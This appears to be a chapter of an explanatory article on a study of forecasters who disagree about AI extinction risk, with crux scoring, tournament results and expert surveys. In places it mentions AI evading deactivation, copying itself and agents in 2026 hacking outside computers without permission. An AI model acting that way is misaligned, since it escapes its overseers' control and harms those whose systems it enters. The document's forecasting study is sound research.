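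### Eight weeks of argument

The researchers recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly. In an earlier forecasting tournament, the eleven sceptics had all put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events, and two were experts. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of these concerned participants. Because the researchers chose people who disagreed, the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

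Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read, debated online and talked by video with someone from the other side. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other group did.

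The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that kept humanity below a million people or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A takeover in which AI ruled over billions of living people would usually not count, though Kulveit and his colleagues would call it an existential catastrophe. One concerned participant lowered their estimate partly by moving some probability from catastrophe to takeover, and that part of the drop is no reason for optimism. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the gap was still large, with medians of 32% and 1%.

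### How to score a crux

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising ones, nearly all of which will have an answer by 2030. A good crux has to be uncertain as well as important, so an event that would completely change someone's mind is a poor crux if they think it will almost certainly never happen.

The study's first measure, the value of information, applies to one person. Suppose Alice gives existential catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, which would raise her estimate to 28%. If it doesn't, her estimate has to fall to 15.7%, because her present estimate must be the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

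0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%

For each answer, the measure compares her new estimate, p, with her old one, q:

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The result is zero if her estimate stays the same, and it grows as the new estimate moves away from the old. Here it is 0.018 if the answer is "yes" and 0.006 if it is "no", or about 0.010 on average. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score 0.500, so this question is worth about 2% as much to Alice.

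A second measure, the value of discrimination, estimates how much closer two people will be once they know the answer. In the study, a sceptic with the pseudonym Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant, put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. They considered whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. If the answer was yes, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly change, so the gap would widen to 30.3 points. If it was no, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2. Combining their views, the researchers gave "yes" a 22% chance:

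0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6

The expected gap is therefore about one point smaller than before. The study's own score, which uses logarithms, puts the reduction at about 5%.

This was the best crux in the study, and it reduced expected disagreement more than any other question did for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. But most of that reduction comes from the chance of a "no", which would reassure people like Yael. If the answer is yes, she and Blake will disagree more than they did in 2023.

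### What would change their minds

The table gives the median answers to some of the questions. Without any further information, the medians for catastrophe were about 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens (concerned / sceptics) | Chance of catastrophe if it does (concerned / sceptics) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
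| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% |

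Each group would learn most if people it already trusted changed their minds. The median sceptic would not change their view at all if leading alignment researchers became much less worried. The concerned group cared most about alignment and the views of alignment researchers, while the sceptics wanted to see demonstrations of AI seeking power, or technology that could kill everyone.

Neither near-term economic growth nor whether AI would write successful apps and academic articles by itself was a useful crux for the median member of either group. Participants spent only about ten minutes on most of these questions, so some questions may have scored badly because they were clumsily worded.

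A much larger economic change would not have settled the argument either. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would be a sign of greater risk, eight thought it would signal less, and four thought it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, and others that people could control very powerful AI. So even the abundance that Altman and Amodei hope for might not settle whether people can control AI.

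These conditional forecasts can change a lot when people think about them for longer. One question was about two AI disasters, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said such disasters would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 37%. When the group spent about an hour on the question, the median was 17%, lower than their estimate without any disasters. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%, perhaps because some people expected the disasters to frighten governments into acting.

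### Have events answered any of the questions?

AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which appears to settle the question about famous mathematical problems, though the study's panel still has to rule on it. The sceptics had thought this twice as likely as the concerned group did. The proof should hardly change either group's view of the risk, and the concerned group had said it would make them slightly less worried.

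The question about copying, resources and deactivation remains open. In the Hugging Face attack, agents gained access to outside computers without permission, which arguably counts as acquiring a resource. But Wijk and colleagues were investigating an incident, and did not test whether the agents could copy themselves or survive a determined attempt to switch them off. Cotra's prediction that agents would probably be able to sustain a hidden operation within six months also implies that she doubted they could do so yet. The question's wording is also ambiguous. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that, on one interpretation, the third condition would be much harder than the others for a model that needs specialised hardware.

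Another question, which came closer to being resolved, was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it had shown power-seeking behaviour. The concerned group had given this a 30% chance and the sceptics 5%. The researchers counted hacking on its own initiative as power-seeking, and the agents in July 2026 plainly did this. It is less clear whether stopping a test counts as disabling the system, since the same model can run again the next day. If it does count, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from about 0.1% to 0.2%. The sceptics had asked for demonstrations, but one of this kind would still leave their estimate far from the concerned group's.

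### Agreement about powerful AI, disagreement about dates

Both groups expected AI to become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median sceptic said 2450 and the median concerned participant said 2045. Some sceptics thought that the last few per cent of tasks would take a very long time, as they have with self-driving cars, or that AI would need much better robots before it could gain power in the physical world.

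The groups also came closer together when the researchers asked about more kinds of harm over a longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a severe fall in well-being:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

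The figures are medians, so they need not add up. They show that the sceptics still saw danger ahead, though many expected it to come later, when people might have had more time to prepare.

The researchers identified four disagreements behind these forecasts:

- how long AI will take to become far more capable than people in every relevant field;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
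- whether killing every human will remain difficult even for an advanced AI;
- how well society will respond to the danger.

METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic supports the concerned group on the first of these. On the second, the attack by OpenAI's agents shows that agents can develop aims their developers never intended, but not that those aims would require anyone's death. The history of the four technologies provides little evidence on the third. The record of self-driving cars gives mixed evidence on the fourth, because California acted before anyone was hurt on the freeway but Waymo's repairs failed.

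### Two starting assumptions

A more general disagreement underlay these four. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that theories about it usually turn out wrong. The concerned group started from the fact that many other species died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would survive alongside something cleverer than themselves.

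The outcome people treat as the default can determine their estimate of extinction risk. Suppose a sceptic thinks that extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance given the ones before. The risk is then 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A concerned person thinks that survival requires three things to go right, each with a 70% chance given the ones before. The chance of survival is then 0.7³, or about 34%, which leaves a risk of about 66%. Both multiplied correctly, but each assumed that the outcome they expect will happen unless a series of events prevents it. To make progress, they would have to argue about that assumption or estimate the same steps.

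In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, one reader suggested that the concerned group relies on theory because it predicts a break with precedent, which the historical record can't support. A second reader agreed that this was probably why, but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade proven forecasters is a strong sign that this one is too. The second reader is right that having to rely on theory doesn't make the theory more likely to be true. The strength of the point about forecasters depends on how far ahead they can forecast well, and most evidence of superforecasters' accuracy comes from questions about the next two years or less.

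### How forecasts from 2022 turned out

The sceptics came from the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that it ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

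By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

| Test of AI | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
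| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030. On each test, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. However, the four results are not independent evidence, because advances in the same language models produced them all.

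Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Forecasters overestimated progress in green technology, and the experts overestimated it more. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The experts' higher expectations of new technology made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on energy. Individual forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

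The results on AI weaken the argument that the risk is low because dangerous AI will take too long to arrive. They are much weaker evidence about what goals such an AI would have or whether people could stop it. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. A larger set of questions will have answers in 2030. On one of them, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would by then agree that artificial general intelligence exists.

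### What larger surveys add

A survey can reach more people than a tournament but gives them less time to think. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. This figure lies between those of the institute's two groups, but it covers more outcomes, since a permanent loss of power would count even if nobody died. Only about 15% of the researchers they contacted took part, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

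Small changes in wording had large effects on the answers. Grace's team asked some respondents how likely it was that people's inability to control AI would cause human extinction or loss of power. The median answer was 10%, compared with 5% when the question covered any way AI might cause the same outcome, even though the narrower possibility can't be more likely than the broader one. Respondents also gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date by which they gave a 50% chance of all occupations being fully automated was 2116.

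CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* explains part of the problem with an example about dice. Suppose you know that one side of a die has a star and two sides do not, but you can't see the other three. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. Both figures are reasonable answers to slightly different questions, and a survey about AI may collect a mixture of both kinds of answer.

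The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, whom it questions repeatedly. Early results in its *Introducing LEAP* showed that experts expected major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about the speed. One question asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge the outcome, and the institute had to correct its account after first treating their answers as ordinary probabilities. If every panellist thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance, the share who eventually say it happened could be close to 0% or 100% rather than 30%.

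Most surveys also leave people to guess which safeguards governments and companies will adopt. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a study of 272 experts that specified this instead. According to MIT Sloan, the experts judged the risks from 2025 to 2030 twice, first assuming that organisations and governments would continue on their present path, and then assuming that they would make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Maya and Leon agreed about what safeguards would do but not about whether governments would adopt them, so their answers could match under each assumption.

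The public is more worried about AI than the people who build it. In 2024 surveys by the Pew Research Center, 56% of AI experts in the United States expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of adults. Pew chose its experts from people who had presented at or written for AI conferences, and people who think a technology is harmful are less likely to work on it. The experts may also know more about AI, so the gap alone doesn't show which group is right. Both surveys predate the attacks by AI agents in 2026.

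Many people are hopeful and afraid at the same time. In a June 2025 Pew survey, 38% of American adults said they were equally concerned and excited about AI's growing use in daily life, while 50% were more concerned than excited and 10% were more excited than concerned. Among the researchers whom Grace and her colleagues surveyed, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these hopeful researchers, about a third of everyone who answered, gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Of the researchers who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

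Some of the institute's sceptics also gave low estimates but were seriously concerned. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", which could make him a pessimist by the definition used here. Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high.
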